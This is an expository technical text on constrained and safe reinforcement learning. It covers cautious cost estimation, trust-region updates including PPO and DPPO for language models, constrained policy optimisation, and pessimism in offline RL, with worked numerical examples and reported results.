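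This margin is wider where the critics' estimates differ more, which usually means they have little data. It does not correct an error they share. If all four estimates were 2 lower, the standard deviation would be the same, and the cautious estimate with k = 0.5 would be 8.8 for a policy whose true cost is 10. Similarly, in a task where the robot had to reach a button while avoiding moving obstacles, even the cautious estimate was not above the true cost early in training. The researchers attribute this to how rarely costs occurred.

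The margin still made a large difference. Without it (k = 0), violations rose significantly, and on two tasks the policy never learned to stay within the limit. Raising k generally lowered cost, but a very high k also limited reward. The experiments used k = 0.5 on every task except one, where k was 0.8. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) uses the same kind of bound with a fixed dataset, where the program cannot collect new data to correct its critics.

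### Keeping the policy near the limit

A margin based on disagreement should shrink as the critics learn, but with an ordinary multiplier the policy may not stay in one place long enough. The multiplier changes gradually, so it is often still high after the policy has become safe and still low after the policy has crossed the limit again. Wu and colleagues therefore use the augmented Lagrangian method, which adds a penalty on the squared distance from the limit. In effect, the policy update uses

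adjusted multiplier = max(0, λ + w × (cautious estimate − d)),

where w sets the strength of the adjustment.

With λ = 3, w = 10 and a limit of 10, a cautious estimate of 10.1 raises the multiplier to 4 at once, and an estimate of 9.9 lowers it to 2. At 9.7 or below, the penalty disappears and training optimises the policy for reward alone. The policy therefore returns quickly after crossing the limit and doesn't move much further below it than necessary. Near a locally optimal policy, the updates to the policy and the multiplier provably converge if w is large enough.

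As the policy settles, new data accumulate around it and the critics' estimates converge, so the margin shrinks and the policy can move closer to the true limit. Wu and colleagues call the combined method CAL. On two tasks, they found that the disagreement between critics fell toward zero while the cautious estimate approached the measured cost. The comparison with measured cost is important because critics trained on the same data could also converge on a wrong estimate.

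The strength w needs tuning. Setting it to zero caused severe swings in reward and cost, while a very high value made reward improve more slowly. The experiments used 10 for most tasks, 100 for one simulated robot and 1,000 for two others.

### A memory of unsafe states

Gao and colleagues raise the cost estimate near places where the policy has already got into trouble. Their method, MICE, stores the states in which the previous policy incurred a cost. It compares each new state with the ten most similar states in this memory and adds an extra cost, which the researchers call intrinsic:

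intrinsic cost = √(sum of similarities), where similarity = 0.001 / (distance² + 0.001).

An identical state has a similarity of 1, and a state at a distance of 0.1 has a similarity of 0.09. The extra cost therefore falls off quickly away from known hazards. The critic's new target is

c + β × intrinsic cost + γ Q̂_c(s′, a′).

The factor β corrects the bias. The program compares the critic's estimate with the discounted cost measured in recent episodes. If the estimate is too low, β rises, and if it is too high, β falls. The formula also makes β fade as training continues, and the proof that the estimate converges to the true value relies on this. The proof covers problems with finitely many states and a separate table entry for each state and action, but the experiments used neural networks.

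In those experiments, the critic's bias approached zero. Replacing the intrinsic cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15 lowered performance, and a constant of 5 produced more frequent violations than a constant of 3. A constant increase gives the policy no information about which states are dangerous, which may be why it worked badly. It resembles the constant conformal margin in engineering, which hardly reduced violations at the designs the solver chose.

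MICE's memory contains only hazards that the agent has already encountered. For tasks such as driving, where collecting unsafe examples is expensive, the paper suggests filling the memory from existing data.

### Violations and lost reward

Across eight simulated tasks with a limit of 25, Gao and colleagues found that MICE had significantly fewer violations than the standard methods, with similar or higher reward. On the four tasks with a speed limit, MICE stayed within the limit throughout training. Wu and colleagues compared CAL with five on-policy methods that used 5 million steps of data. CAL reached a similar reward with much less data and fewer violations during training. None of the five methods met the limit on every task.

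A trial of CAL on an advertising platform suggests that a cautious method need not earn less. The policy, which could be updated only once a week, placed bids for 47,244 advertisers to maximise their total payments while meeting each advertiser's target return. In the fourth week, CAL missed the target return in 17.3% of cases, compared with 19.5% to 23.1% for four other methods, and its total payments were more than twice those of the next best method.

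*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) reports how much a different kind of caution reduces reward. The paper tests WCSAC, a version of SAC-Lag that applies the limit to the average cost of the worst episodes, such as the worst half. This margin guards against bad luck in the environment, so it would remain even if the critic were perfect. The table shows averages over ten training runs.

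| Task and cost limit | Method | Average cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal, limit 10 | SAC-Lag | 15.5 | 35.1 |
| | WCSAC, worst 50% of episodes | 5.0 | 33.8 |
| | WCSAC, worst 25% | 3.9 | 32.1 |
| Press a button, limit 10 | SAC-Lag | 19.7 | 14.6 |
| | WCSAC, worst 50% | 6.7 | 14.2 |
| | WCSAC, worst 25% | 4.7 | 10.1 |
| Manage a building's energy, limit 720 | SAC-Lag | 772.6 | −605.9 |
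| | WCSAC, worst 5% | 623.3 | −1,417.6 |

Guarding against the worst half of episodes cut the average cost by about two thirds and the reward by 3% to 4%. The stricter setting cut the reward by 9% on the first task and 31% on the second. In the building, where reward falls as electricity demand rises, the loss of reward was much larger. SAC-Lag earned some of its higher reward by breaking the limit, so these figures overstate how much reward a safe policy had to give up.

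In an independent test on simulated driving, Li and colleagues compared CAL with a version of SAC-Lag and with their own method, COX-Q, which predicts the whole range of possible costs and restricts exploration that would raise cost. They trained each method once, so small differences could be due to chance.

| Collisions in 2,000 test drives | SAC-Lag | CAL | COX-Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | 194 | 186 | 99 |
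| Intersection | 33 | 23 | 12 |
| T-junction | 55 | 36 | 21 |

CAL also had no serious traffic violations, while SAC-Lag had 18 at the intersection and 24 at the T-junction. But CAL ran out of time on 17 drives at the T-junction, which SAC-Lag never did. Each accident had a cost of 10 and the limit was 0.01, which allows one accident in 1,000 drives. No method came close to that, so the test compares how far each method reduced accidents, not how well it kept to an achievable limit.

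When the same researchers set a lower cost for driving off the road than for a collision, the car learned to leave the road instead of learning to avoid collisions. Even perfect cost estimates would have led to the same behaviour, because the fault was in the costs the researchers had chosen.

### Whether data are sparse at the limit

In the on-policy methods that Gao and colleagues measured, the critics' cost estimates stayed too low even though the current policy was collecting fresh data. CAL's critics, however, became more accurate once the policy stopped swinging back and forth. This partly supports the view that sparse data is an unlikely cause of error when a policy settles at the limit, since it collects a great deal of data there.

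This is partly because the limit applies to a policy's average cost, so a policy can be at the limit without spending much time in dangerous states. If each unsafe step costs 1, a limit of 10 over 400 steps allows a cost on only 2.5% of steps. A critic can be trained on millions of steps and still have few examples of what leads to a collision. An action that causes a collision 1% of the time has a 37% chance of causing none in 100 attempts, and it will then look perfectly safe. Li and colleagues concluded that, because costs were so rare on the navigation tasks, underestimating them was a bigger obstacle than poor exploration.

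The policy may also spend less time at the limit than the argument assumes. Liu and colleagues describe a cycle in which the multiplier falls once the policy is safe, reward dominates the objective, and the policy leaves the safe region again. They suggest that critics trained mostly outside or near the limit can be unreliable well inside it. If so, data are sparse on the safe side of the limit, the opposite of what happens when people collect data cautiously.

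Even a policy that stays at the limit mostly produces data about its own actions. These data are enough to measure its current cost and so to set the multiplier. To improve the policy, however, the critic must also judge actions that the policy rarely takes, and there are few data about those. On what seems the best reading of the evidence, even plentiful experience at the limit provides little information about rare costs and untried actions.

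Caution can make the second shortage worse. The policy tends to choose actions whose cost it underestimates, and the resulting data tend to correct the error, but it avoids actions whose cost it overestimates, so those errors can persist. McCarthy and colleagues showed this in a small maze with a cost limit of 5. A short path usually cost 2 but cost 20 when a guard was present, which happened in 15% of episodes. A longer path always cost 4. WCSAC, set to limit the cost of the worst 5% of episodes, should have learned to take the longer path, but did so in only 60% of training runs. In the others it took neither path, apparently because it overestimated the cost of the longer one and did not explore it enough.

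The remedy was to choose actions during training using optimistic estimates of cost and reward, while still training the final policy on cautious ones. With this change, every run found the longer path. When the guard was present in only 10% of episodes, the success rate rose from 30% to 80%. The method does not guarantee safety during training, so it suits simulators better than settings where a mistake does real damage.

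## Policy updates inside a trust region

To improve a policy, many reinforcement-learning methods, including those most often used to train language models, use data the policy has collected to predict how a changed version would perform. They maximise a surrogate objective, a formula that approximates the new policy's total reward and is accurate only for small changes. Each update should therefore stay within a trust region, the set of policies close enough to the current one for the surrogate to be reliable. Within that region, the policy with the highest surrogate value usually lies at the edge, where the approximation tends to be worst.

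### The surrogate objective

The surrogate uses advantages. The advantage of an action is

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where Q(s, a) is again the expected total reward after taking action a in state s, and V(s) is its average over the current policy's own choices in that state. A positive advantage means that the action is better than the policy's usual behaviour in that state.

Kakade and Langford showed in 2002 that the difference in total reward between a new policy π′ and the current policy π is exactly

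J(π′) − J(π) = 1/(1 − γ) × E[A(s, a)],

where γ is the discount factor and the average covers the states and actions of the new policy. The program has no data from the new policy, so the surrogate averages over the current policy's states instead. It also multiplies each recorded advantage by the probability ratio π′(a|s) / π(a|s). If the new policy would choose an action twice as often, each recorded use of that action counts twice. On average, the ratios correct exactly for the change in actions, but nothing corrects for the change in the states that those actions lead to.

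This omission hardly matters for a small step. The surrogate's error depends on the change in state frequencies multiplied by the new policy's average advantage in those states. Both factors are zero at the current policy, because the state frequencies have not changed and the policy's own advantages average zero in every state. Both grow in proportion to a small step, so the error grows with the square of the step. The surrogate is therefore exact to first order, meaning that it has the same value and slope as the true reward at the current policy.

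Suppose a delivery robot passes two junctions and earns a reward of 1 if it turns left at exactly one of them. Its policy is a single number p, the probability of turning left at each junction. With p = 0.3, it succeeds with probability 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. The surrogate predicts a gain of 0.08 for every 0.1 increase in p.

| New p | Predicted change in reward | True change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | +0.08 | +0.06 |
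| 0.5 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| 0.7 | +0.32 | 0 |
| 1.0 | +0.56 | −0.42 |

The surrogate estimates the value of a left turn at one junction as if the robot still turned left only 30% of the time at the other. Its maximum is therefore at p = 1, where the robot never succeeds. If p may change by at most 0.1, the update stops at 0.4 and the robot improves, though by less than predicted. If p may change by 0.4, the update moves it to 0.7 and the robot succeeds no more often than before. If the robot instead had to turn left at both junctions, the surrogate would underestimate the gain from raising p.

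### Approximation error and sampling noise

The robot's advantages were exact, so the whole error came from the approximation. A real program estimates advantages from a limited sample, which adds noise. Suppose a policy has 100 parameters and is already optimal, so the true slope for each parameter is zero and the estimated slope is pure noise, say with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the program moves a distance of 0.1 in the direction with the steepest estimated slope, the estimated gain is about 0.1 × 0.1 × √100 = 0.1, but the true gain is at most zero. With 10,000 parameters, the estimated gain would be about 1. This is the optimizer's curse again, because the program uses the same data to choose the direction and to estimate its value.

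Probability ratios can amplify the noise. If the current policy chooses an action 1% of the time and the new policy would choose it 10% of the time, each sample of that action gets a weight of ten. In a batch of 2,000 steps, about 20 samples would make up a tenth of the surrogate's total weight.

Collecting four times as much data halves the noise but leaves the approximation error unchanged. Halving the step cuts the approximation error to about a quarter and the false gain from noise to half. A smaller trust region reduces both errors but slows learning, so collecting more data is better when noise is the main cause of error.

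### TRPO's constraint and PPO's clipping

Schulman and colleagues introduced trust region policy optimization (TRPO) in 2015. It maximises the surrogate while keeping the KL divergence between the new policy and the current one at or below δ. KL divergence is the average log ratio of the new policy's probabilities to the current policy's, taken over the new policy's choices, and it is zero when the two policies are the same. The theory requires a limit on the divergence in every state, but TRPO limits the average over the states it has visited.

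TRPO computes each update using a linear approximation of the surrogate. A sloping line has no peak inside the trust region, so the proposed step always ends at the edge. The next trust region is centred on the updated policy, whereas the KL penalty in language-model fine-tuning measures distance from a fixed reference policy.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues published in 2017, is simpler to compute and became the standard method for language models. It drops the explicit constraint. For each recorded action, with probability ratio r and estimated advantage A, it maximises

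min(r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A),

where the clip function holds r between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, a common choice, an action with a positive advantage earns no further credit once its probability has risen by 20%. For an action with a negative advantage, there is no further credit once its probability has fallen by 20%.

The minimum matters when the policy has moved the wrong way. Suppose a good action with an advantage of 1 has become half as likely (r = 0.5). With clipping alone, the objective would be 0.8 and small changes in r would not affect it. The minimum is 0.5, so the objective still increases as the action becomes more likely again.

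"Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" (2017) calls this objective a pessimistic bound, because it is never higher than the unclipped surrogate. This prevents the program from counting ever larger gains on the actions it has sampled. But the objective does not bound the true reward, so if the surrogate is too high because the new policy would visit different states, the clipped objective can be too high as well. Clipping also doesn't stop PPO from making a bad action more likely when its estimated advantage is positive by luck. The clipping range stays the same however uncertain the advantage is, whereas a margin based on disagreement between critics widens with uncertainty.

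Clipping does not keep the policy within a fixed distance either. Once a good action's ratio passes 1.2, the objective no longer depends on that ratio, so it provides no gradient to bring the ratio back down. Updates for other actions can push the ratio further, because all actions share the same network.

### Surrogate and true reward during training

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, compared the surrogate with the true reward for simulated robots learning to walk or hop. TRPO and PPO each used about 2,000 steps of experience per update, the usual amount at the time. At several stages of training, the researchers moved the policy along its update direction and measured both quantities, using a million steps for each estimate of the true reward. Early in training the two agreed fairly well. Later, moves that raised the surrogate often lowered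 the true reward.

The researchers then gave each update several orders of magnitude more data. For TRPO, the surrogate now matched the true reward much more closely, which suggests that its earlier failures came mostly from sampling noise. PPO's updates still lowered the true reward. More data cannot remove approximation error, and PPO does not enforce a maximum distance, so its steps may have gone too far, though the study did not test this explanation.

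On the humanoid robot, the usual estimates of the best direction were very noisy. Ilyas and colleagues found that they correlated poorly with an estimate based on ten million steps, and the correlation was sometimes zero or negative. The networks that predicted state values, which the program needs to calculate advantages, were off by about 50% on one walking task. The policies still kept improving, so an update evidently does not have to be accurate to be useful on average. These results come from small networks and 2018 methods, and they do not establish how often updates fail in current systems.

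### A bound for language models

When a language model writes a response, each token (a word or part of one) is an action, and the state is the prompt plus everything written so far. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, derived a bound for this setting. For responses of up to T tokens,

true gain ≥ surrogate gain − 2ξT(T − 1)D².

Here ξ is the largest possible absolute reward, and D is the largest total variation distance, over all states, between the two policies' next-token probabilities. This distance is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability. The penalty grows roughly with the square of the length because a change at one token alters the states in which the model chooses every later token.

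With T = 1,000 and rewards between 0 and 1, the penalty reaches 1 when D is about 0.0007. Above that, the bound can guarantee an improvement only if the surrogate predicts a gain of more than 1, which is larger than any possible gain. A second bound uses the total distance expected over a whole response instead of the distance at the worst state, and its penalty is 4ξ times that total. This penalty reaches 1 when the total is 0.25, an average of 0.00025 per token. Neither bound can guarantee improvement for updates as large as those that worked in the paper's experiments.

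### What clipping misjudges

The bounds depend on total variation distance, but PPO uses only the probability ratio r for the sampled token. The distance equals half the average of |r − 1| over all tokens, weighted by the old policy's probabilities, so a single ratio gives a very noisy estimate of it. Qi and colleagues illustrate the problem with two tokens.

| | Old probability | New probability | Ratio | Probability moved | Within PPO's range of 0.8 to 1.2? |
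|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare token | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.0099 | No |
| Common token | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.19 | Yes |

PPO treats the change to the rare token as extreme and allows the change to the common token, even though the change to the common token moves about 19 times as much probability. This happens often in a language model, whose vocabulary has many thousands of tokens, most of them rare.

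Their alternative, divergence proximal policy optimization (DPPO), blocks an update if it would move the token's probability further from its old value and the distance between the two policies already exceeds a threshold. Storing probabilities for the full vocabulary would take too much memory, so the simplest version measures only how far the sampled token's probability has moved. A version that tracked the 20 most likely tokens performed about equally well.

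Qi and colleagues first tested stability on 1,460 mathematics problems that a small model was known to be able to solve, so a sound method should approach a perfect score. Methods with no trust region eventually collapsed, even with very small steps. DPPO achieved nearly perfect scores when the researchers centred its trust region on the probabilities that had produced the responses, but failed otherwise. The choice of centre matters because the software that generates responses and the software that trains the model can assign different probabilities to the same token, even with identical model weights.

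They then looked for the smallest restriction that prevented the collapse. It was enough to block updates that had lowered the probability of a token in a poorly rewarded response by 0.5 or more. A threshold of 0.8 was too loose. At most 0.5% of updates met the stricter threshold, yet blocking them stabilised training, which is good evidence that they caused the collapse. The successful threshold is about 700 times the distance at which the first bound stops being informative. The theory therefore explains why a trust region is needed but is little help in choosing its size.

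Clipping also slowed learning. In another experiment, the researchers removed the clipping limits for tokens with a probability below 0.1, and the model learned much faster. Removing only the upper limit helped little. Removing only the lower limit gave a fast start followed by a decline, because the model's choices became too uniform.

In five larger experiments with models of 8 billion and 30 billion parameters, DPPO learned faster and scored higher on mathematics competition problems than two established methods, both of which were unstable in some runs. One of them was GRPO, a variant of PPO that compares each response's reward with the average for the same prompt. DPPO also achieved higher scores from a reward model, a model trained on human judgements to rate responses. These scores alone are weak evidence of better responses, because a method that optimises better can also exploit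 a reward model's mistakes better. However, one of the resulting models won about 80% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, a separate benchmark.

### Adding a cost limit

Constrained policy optimization (CPO) adds a cost limit to TRPO. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) use a second surrogate that predicts the new policy's cost from cost advantages A_c. The update maximises the reward surrogate within the trust region, subject to

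J_c(π) + 1/(1 − γ) × E[A_c(s, a)] ≤ d,

where J_c(π) is the current policy's cost and d is the cost limit. If both constraints are active, the new policy lies at the edge of the trust region and at the predicted cost limit, so any underestimate of its cost puts it over the limit.

Achiam and colleagues prove that the new policy's true cost is at most

d + √(2δ) × γ × ε_c / (1 − γ)².

Here δ is the largest KL divergence allowed, and ε_c is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's expected cost advantage. The second term bounds only the surrogate's error, because the update keeps the predicted cost within d. That error depends on total variation distance, which is at most the square root of half the KL divergence.

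With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε_c = 1, the second term is 0.1414 × 0.99 / 0.0001, or about 1,400. If each step costs between 0 and 1, the total discounted cost cannot exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The bound therefore allows a violation about 14 times the highest possible cost. Reducing the second term to 1 would require a δ of about 0.000000005, two million times smaller. The paper also describes an update that is certain to meet the limit, but notes that its steps would be too small to be practical.

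Even this loose bound leaves out estimation error, because it assumes that the program has the exact cost of the current policy and the exact advantage of every action. When Gao and colleagues measured CPO's cost critic, they found that its estimates were consistently too low.

Before accepting a step, CPO checks the estimated constraints and shortens the step if it would violate them. If the current policy is so far over the limit that no policy in the trust region would meet it, CPO ignores reward and only reduces cost. In most of the experiments, the researchers also added a safety margin to the cost, using a learned model's estimate of the probability of soon entering an unsafe state. This margin offset almost all of the remaining violations, which were small even without it.

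Across five tasks with simulated robots, CPO brought the cost, including this margin on the tasks that used it, almost exactly to the limit. Ordinary TRPO broke the limit on these tasks, which confirms that the limit was active. CPO calculates the penalty weight on cost from scratch at every update. A Lagrangian method, which adjusts the weight only gradually, let costs spike on one task when the robot learned to run. A fixed weight was also difficult to choose, since on the same task a weight of 1 led to huge costs and a weight of 5 led to policies that earned no reward.

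### Reshaping the region near the limit

CPO's cost constraint has no effect until a single step could reach the limit. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, argue that this, together with noisy cost estimates, makes CPO swing back and forth across the limit. Their method, C-TRPO, instead measures distance so that a step toward the limit counts as longer than an equally large step away from it or along it.

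The new distance is the KL divergence plus β times a barrier term. If the current policy's cost is m below the limit and the new policy's predicted cost is higher by x, the barrier used in the experiments is

(m − x) × log((m − x) / m) + x.

With β = 1 and a trust region of size 0.01, a policy with a margin of 1 can raise its predicted cost by at most 0.14 in one update, and a policy with a margin of 0.1 can raise it by at most 0.04. The trust region excludes any policy with a predicted cost above the limit. Every policy inside it would be safe if the program could measure the distance exactly, but the program has to estimate the current cost and predict the new one, so it can still cross the limit. When that happens, C-TRPO only reduces cost until the estimate has fallen to 80% of the limit, which keeps it from returning to the edge immediately.

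Milosevic and colleagues compared C-TRPO with nine other methods on eight tasks. On average across the tasks, C-TRPO's final policies met the limit, while CPO's did not. C-TRPO also had a lower total of violations during training than the other methods with high rewards.

Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) obtained less favourable results in *CSPO*, where they tested both methods against their own with a cost limit of 25. The table shows the seven tasks that have figures for both methods.

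| Task | CPO cost | C-TRPO cost | CPO reward | C-TRPO reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed limit | 19.6 | 18.0 | 3,056 | 3,043 |
| Humanoid, speed limit | 18.3 | 15.9 | 6,213 | 5,451 |
| Hopper, speed limit | 28.1 | 23.2 | 1,639 | 1,597 |
| Point robot, reach a goal | 26.9 | 24.8 | 22.6 | 19.3 |
| Point robot, press a button | 25.0 | 28.9 | 7.0 | 6.5 |
| Car, reach a goal | 27.4 | 28.3 | 26.7 | 23.1 |
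| Car, press a button | 33.3 | 34.8 | 0.85 | 0.65 |

C-TRPO ended above the limit on three of the nine tasks in the full test, with a higher cost than CPO on all three. Its reward was lower than CPO's on all seven tasks in the table. The two studies do not necessarily conflict, because the average cost over several tasks can be within the limit even if the cost on some of them is above it.

All three of C-TRPO's violations were on navigation tasks, where the robot has to avoid hazards and most steps cost nothing. Rare costs are hard to estimate, and the barrier uses the same estimates as CPO's constraint. If the cost critic estimates a cost of 22 for a policy whose true cost is 28, the reshaped region will be in the wrong place. Milosevic and colleagues found that C-TRPO's performance depended closely on accurate cost estimates. The reshaped region therefore seems to help with overshooting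 but not with a cost critic whose estimates are too low.

The competing method, CSPO, stayed within the limit on all nine tasks. Whenever the estimated cost is too high, it adds a correction whose size depends on how quickly the cost changes with the policy. Belouadah and colleagues chose the strength of this correction separately for the speed and navigation tasks.

### A margin based on variance

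CPO and C-TRPO limit the average cost, so a policy can still exceed the limit in many episodes. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) instead limits the probability that an episode exceeds it. One way to estimate that probability is to count violations, but when violations are rare, a batch of episodes may contain few or none.

Their method, Canary, uses the mean and standard deviation of the cost, which draw on every episode. Cantelli's inequality says how likely a quantity with a given mean and standard deviation is to exceed a threshold in the worst case, whatever its distribution. It guarantees that at most a share q of episodes break the limit if

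mean cost + √(1/q − 1) × standard deviation ≤ cost limit.

For a target of 2%, the multiplier is √49 = 7. If the limit is 150 and the standard deviation is 10, the mean cost must be 80 or less. For normally distributed costs, a multiplier of about 2 would be enough. The program predicts the change in both quantities with trust-region surrogates, as CPO does for average cost.

Tangri and Calliess tested the method on three simulated tasks, with a target of 2% and 30 training runs each. Here CPO had to limit the share of episodes with a violation, which it estimated by counting those episodes. CVaR-CPO, another trust-region method, limits the average cost of the worst 2% of episodes.

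| Task | Method | Episodes over the limit | Runs that met the 2% target | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run on a limited battery | Canary | 0.2% | 100% | 81 |
| | CVaR-CPO | 3.8% | 0% | 123 |
| | CPO | 3.0% | 0% | 203 |
| Reach a goal among hazards | Canary | 1.1% | 87% | 4.0 |
| | CVaR-CPO | 1.5% | 87% | 6.4 |
| | CPO | 6.0% | 0% | 12.1 |
| Cross a frozen lake | Canary | 1.6% | 87% | 0.67 |
| | CVaR-CPO | 2.0% | 53% | 0.93 |
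| | CPO | 4.1% | 7% | 0.96 |

Canary had the fewest violations on every task, but it earned 30% to 67% less reward than CPO. CPO earned some of that extra reward by exceeding the target. Comparing Canary with CVaR-CPO on the hazard task is fairer, because both met the target in the same number of runs. CVaR-CPO had a higher average reward, but both averages were uncertain enough that the difference could be due to chance.

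Canary failed to satisfy its own constraint in every run on the first two tasks, where the mean cost was typically 6.1 and 5.0 standard deviations below the limit instead of the required 7. Most of these policies still met the 2% target, because the inequality allows for a worse distribution of costs than the one that occurred. But assuming a normal distribution would have understated the violation rate at these distances by a factor of about two million on the first task and 30,000 on the second.

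The variance margin mainly guards against bad luck in individual episodes. Its worst-case bound, like CPO's, assumes exact advantages, so a program that underestimates the mean or the variance will set the margin too low. The margin's benefit over counting also depends on most episodes having some cost. If nearly all episodes have zero cost, the mean and standard deviation depend on the same few episodes as the count, so they are just as hard to estimate.

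## Choosing a policy from a fixed dataset

A trust-region method collects new data after every update, so a bad step shows up in the next batch. In offline reinforcement learning, the program must choose a policy from one fixed dataset, such as a warehouse's control logs, without trying anything out. If it overestimates the value of an action that rarely occurs in the data, it collects no new data that could correct the error.

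In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) demonstrated the problem with a simulated hopping robot. Two programs used the same algorithm and learned from the same million steps of data, but only one chose the actions recorded in that data. The other did much worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged. When the researchers trained a program on an expert's data, it quickly learned to take actions the expert would not have taken, because its critic overestimated their value, a mistake they call extrapolation error.

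### How well the data cover a policy

The coverage coefficient measures how well a dataset represents the choices a new policy would make. For a single decision it is

C = E[π(a) / π_D(a)],

where π is the new policy, π_D is the policy that collected the data, and the average is over the new policy's choices. Suppose the data policy chose action A 99% of the time and action B 1% of the time. A policy that always chooses A has a coefficient of 1.01, and one that always chooses B has a coefficient of 100. Dividing the number of recorded decisions by C gives a rough count of the useful ones, so 10,000 records contain about 100 that help to judge the policy of always choosing B. If the new policy takes an action that the data policy never took, C is infinite. Much of the theory uses the largest ratio instead of the average. For a policy that tosses a coin between A and B, the average is about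 25 and the largest ratio is 50.

The ratios for individual actions multiply over many steps. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, describe an environment with one state and two actions, where the data policy chose at random. A policy that always takes the same action has a ratio of 2 at each step, which becomes about a million after 20 steps. Yet the policy is easy to judge, because each record of an action is informative whatever came before it. Methods that learn a value for each state and action can use this. Their coverage depends on the ratio between how often the two policies visit each combination of state and action, which is still 2 here.

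A method that takes its estimates at face value needs data covering every policy it might choose, since one large overestimate is enough to mislead it. A pessimistic method, which ranks policies by a low estimate of their value, needs coverage of only one good policy. *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) proves that the reward lost by a pessimistic method is at most about

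√(H³ × S × C* / n),

ignoring constants and logarithms. H is the number of steps in an episode, S the number of states, n the number of recorded episodes, and C* the largest ratio for the best policy. If C* is 100 instead of 1, the same guarantee requires 100 times as many episodes. If C* is infinite, no method can guarantee an improvement on the data policy, according to a result of Rashidinejad and colleagues that *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes.

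### The argument for pessimism

Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, explain this difference with a bound that applies to any choice made from estimates. Let f(x) be the true value of option x, f* the highest true value and f̂(x) the estimate. Choosing the highest estimate loses at most

min over x of [(f* − f(x)) + (f(x) − f̂(x))] + max over x of [f̂(x) − f(x)].

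The first term is small if at least one good option is not badly underestimated, but the second is small only if no option is badly overestimated. Pessimism shrinks the second term and enlarges the first. This usually helps overall because the first term depends on a single option.

Their example has 1,000 actions that each either succeed or fail. The first succeeds 99% of the time and appears 10,000 times in the data. The other 999 succeed 1% of the time and each appear once. At least one of the 999 will almost certainly have succeeded on its only attempt, giving it an estimated success rate of 100%, so the plain rule nearly always picks a bad action. Using a lower bound avoids this, because one success in one attempt gives a 95% lower bound of only 5%, while the bound for the first action is above 98%.

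Buckman and colleagues argue that real problems resemble this example, even though it looks contrived. There are far more possible policies than data, most policies are bad, and the data usually come from a few similar policies. They also note that the amount of pessimism must vary between options, since subtracting the same constant from every estimate would not change the choice.

One form of pessimism subtracts a penalty from each estimate based on its uncertainty, and this penalty shrinks as data accumulate. Another form, which the paper calls proximal, penalises any departure from the data policy. This penalty does not shrink with more data, so the method may never reach the best policy.

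Buckman and colleagues tested both forms on an 8 × 8 grid, where a move went in a random direction 20% of the time. They varied the data policy from random to optimal and the amount of data from 1 to 200,000 steps. The plain method did badly when the data came from a nearly deterministic policy, because many states were missing from the data, but it approached the best policy as the data grew. Imitation was only as good as the data policy. The proximal method did somewhat better than imitation, and the uncertainty penalty gave the best results overall.

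They then trained neural networks on 500,000 steps from each of four simplified Atari games, known as MinAtar. They tested only the proximal form here, because they knew of no sound way to measure a neural network's uncertainty. It matched near-optimal data policies and improved somewhat on more exploratory ones, whereas the plain method did well only with exploratory data. In Freeway, however, the proximal method barely improved on imitation, while the plain method came close to the best possible score on some datasets.

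### When caution loses

Suppose arm A has a true value of 0.5, and a dataset has 100 samples of A and one sample of arm B, each with noise of standard deviation 1. The standard error, which is the standard deviation of the estimated average, is 0.1 for A and 1 for B. The plain rule picks the arm with the higher average. A pessimistic rule subtracts one standard error from each average before comparing them, and an optimistic rule adds one. The table shows how often each rule picks B, and how much value it loses on average compared with always picking the better arm.

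| Rule | Picks B when B is worth 0.3 | Average loss | Picks B when B is worth 0.7 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 14% | 0.03 | 24% | 0.15 |
| Plain | 42% | 0.08 | 58% | 0.08 |
| Optimistic | 76% | 0.15 | 86% | 0.03 |

When B is worth 0.3 and the plain rule picks it, B's estimate averages about 1.22, an example of the optimizer's curse. Pessimism prevents most of these mistakes. But if B is worth 0.7, pessimism usually rejects the better arm, and the optimistic rule does best. If the two cases are equally likely, the plain rule has a slightly lower average loss than the other two. With 100 samples of each arm, all three rules would make the same choice and be wrong about 8% of the time.

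Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, prove that this symmetry is general for problems with a single decision. They study rules that rank each option by

average + α / √(number of samples),

where α is negative for pessimism, zero for the plain rule and positive for optimism. Within a wide range of α, every such rule is minimax optimal up to a logarithmic factor, meaning that no other rule has a much smaller loss in its worst case. The worst case depends on the option with the fewest samples. A pessimistic rule does badly if that option is the best one, and an optimistic rule does badly if it is a poor one.

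They also proved that no rule comes close to the best achievable loss on every individual problem. For any rule that does well on one problem, there is another problem on which its loss is arbitrarily many times larger than that of some other minimax-optimal rule.

Pessimism outperforms the other two rules only when Xiao and colleagues weight problems by difficulty. Suppose each option's true value lies within its own margin of the estimate. The pessimistic rule chooses the option with the highest lower bound, so its choice is worth at least as much as the best option's lower bound. The loss is therefore at most twice the best option's margin, however uncertain the other estimates are. Xiao and colleagues define a problem's difficulty as the error in estimating the best option's value when that option is already known. Relative to this difficulty, the pessimistic rule's loss grows no faster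 than the square root of the logarithm of the sample size, while the losses of the other two rules can grow faster. The criterion favours pessimism partly by construction, because it gives less weight to large losses when the best option has little data, which is where pessimism fails.

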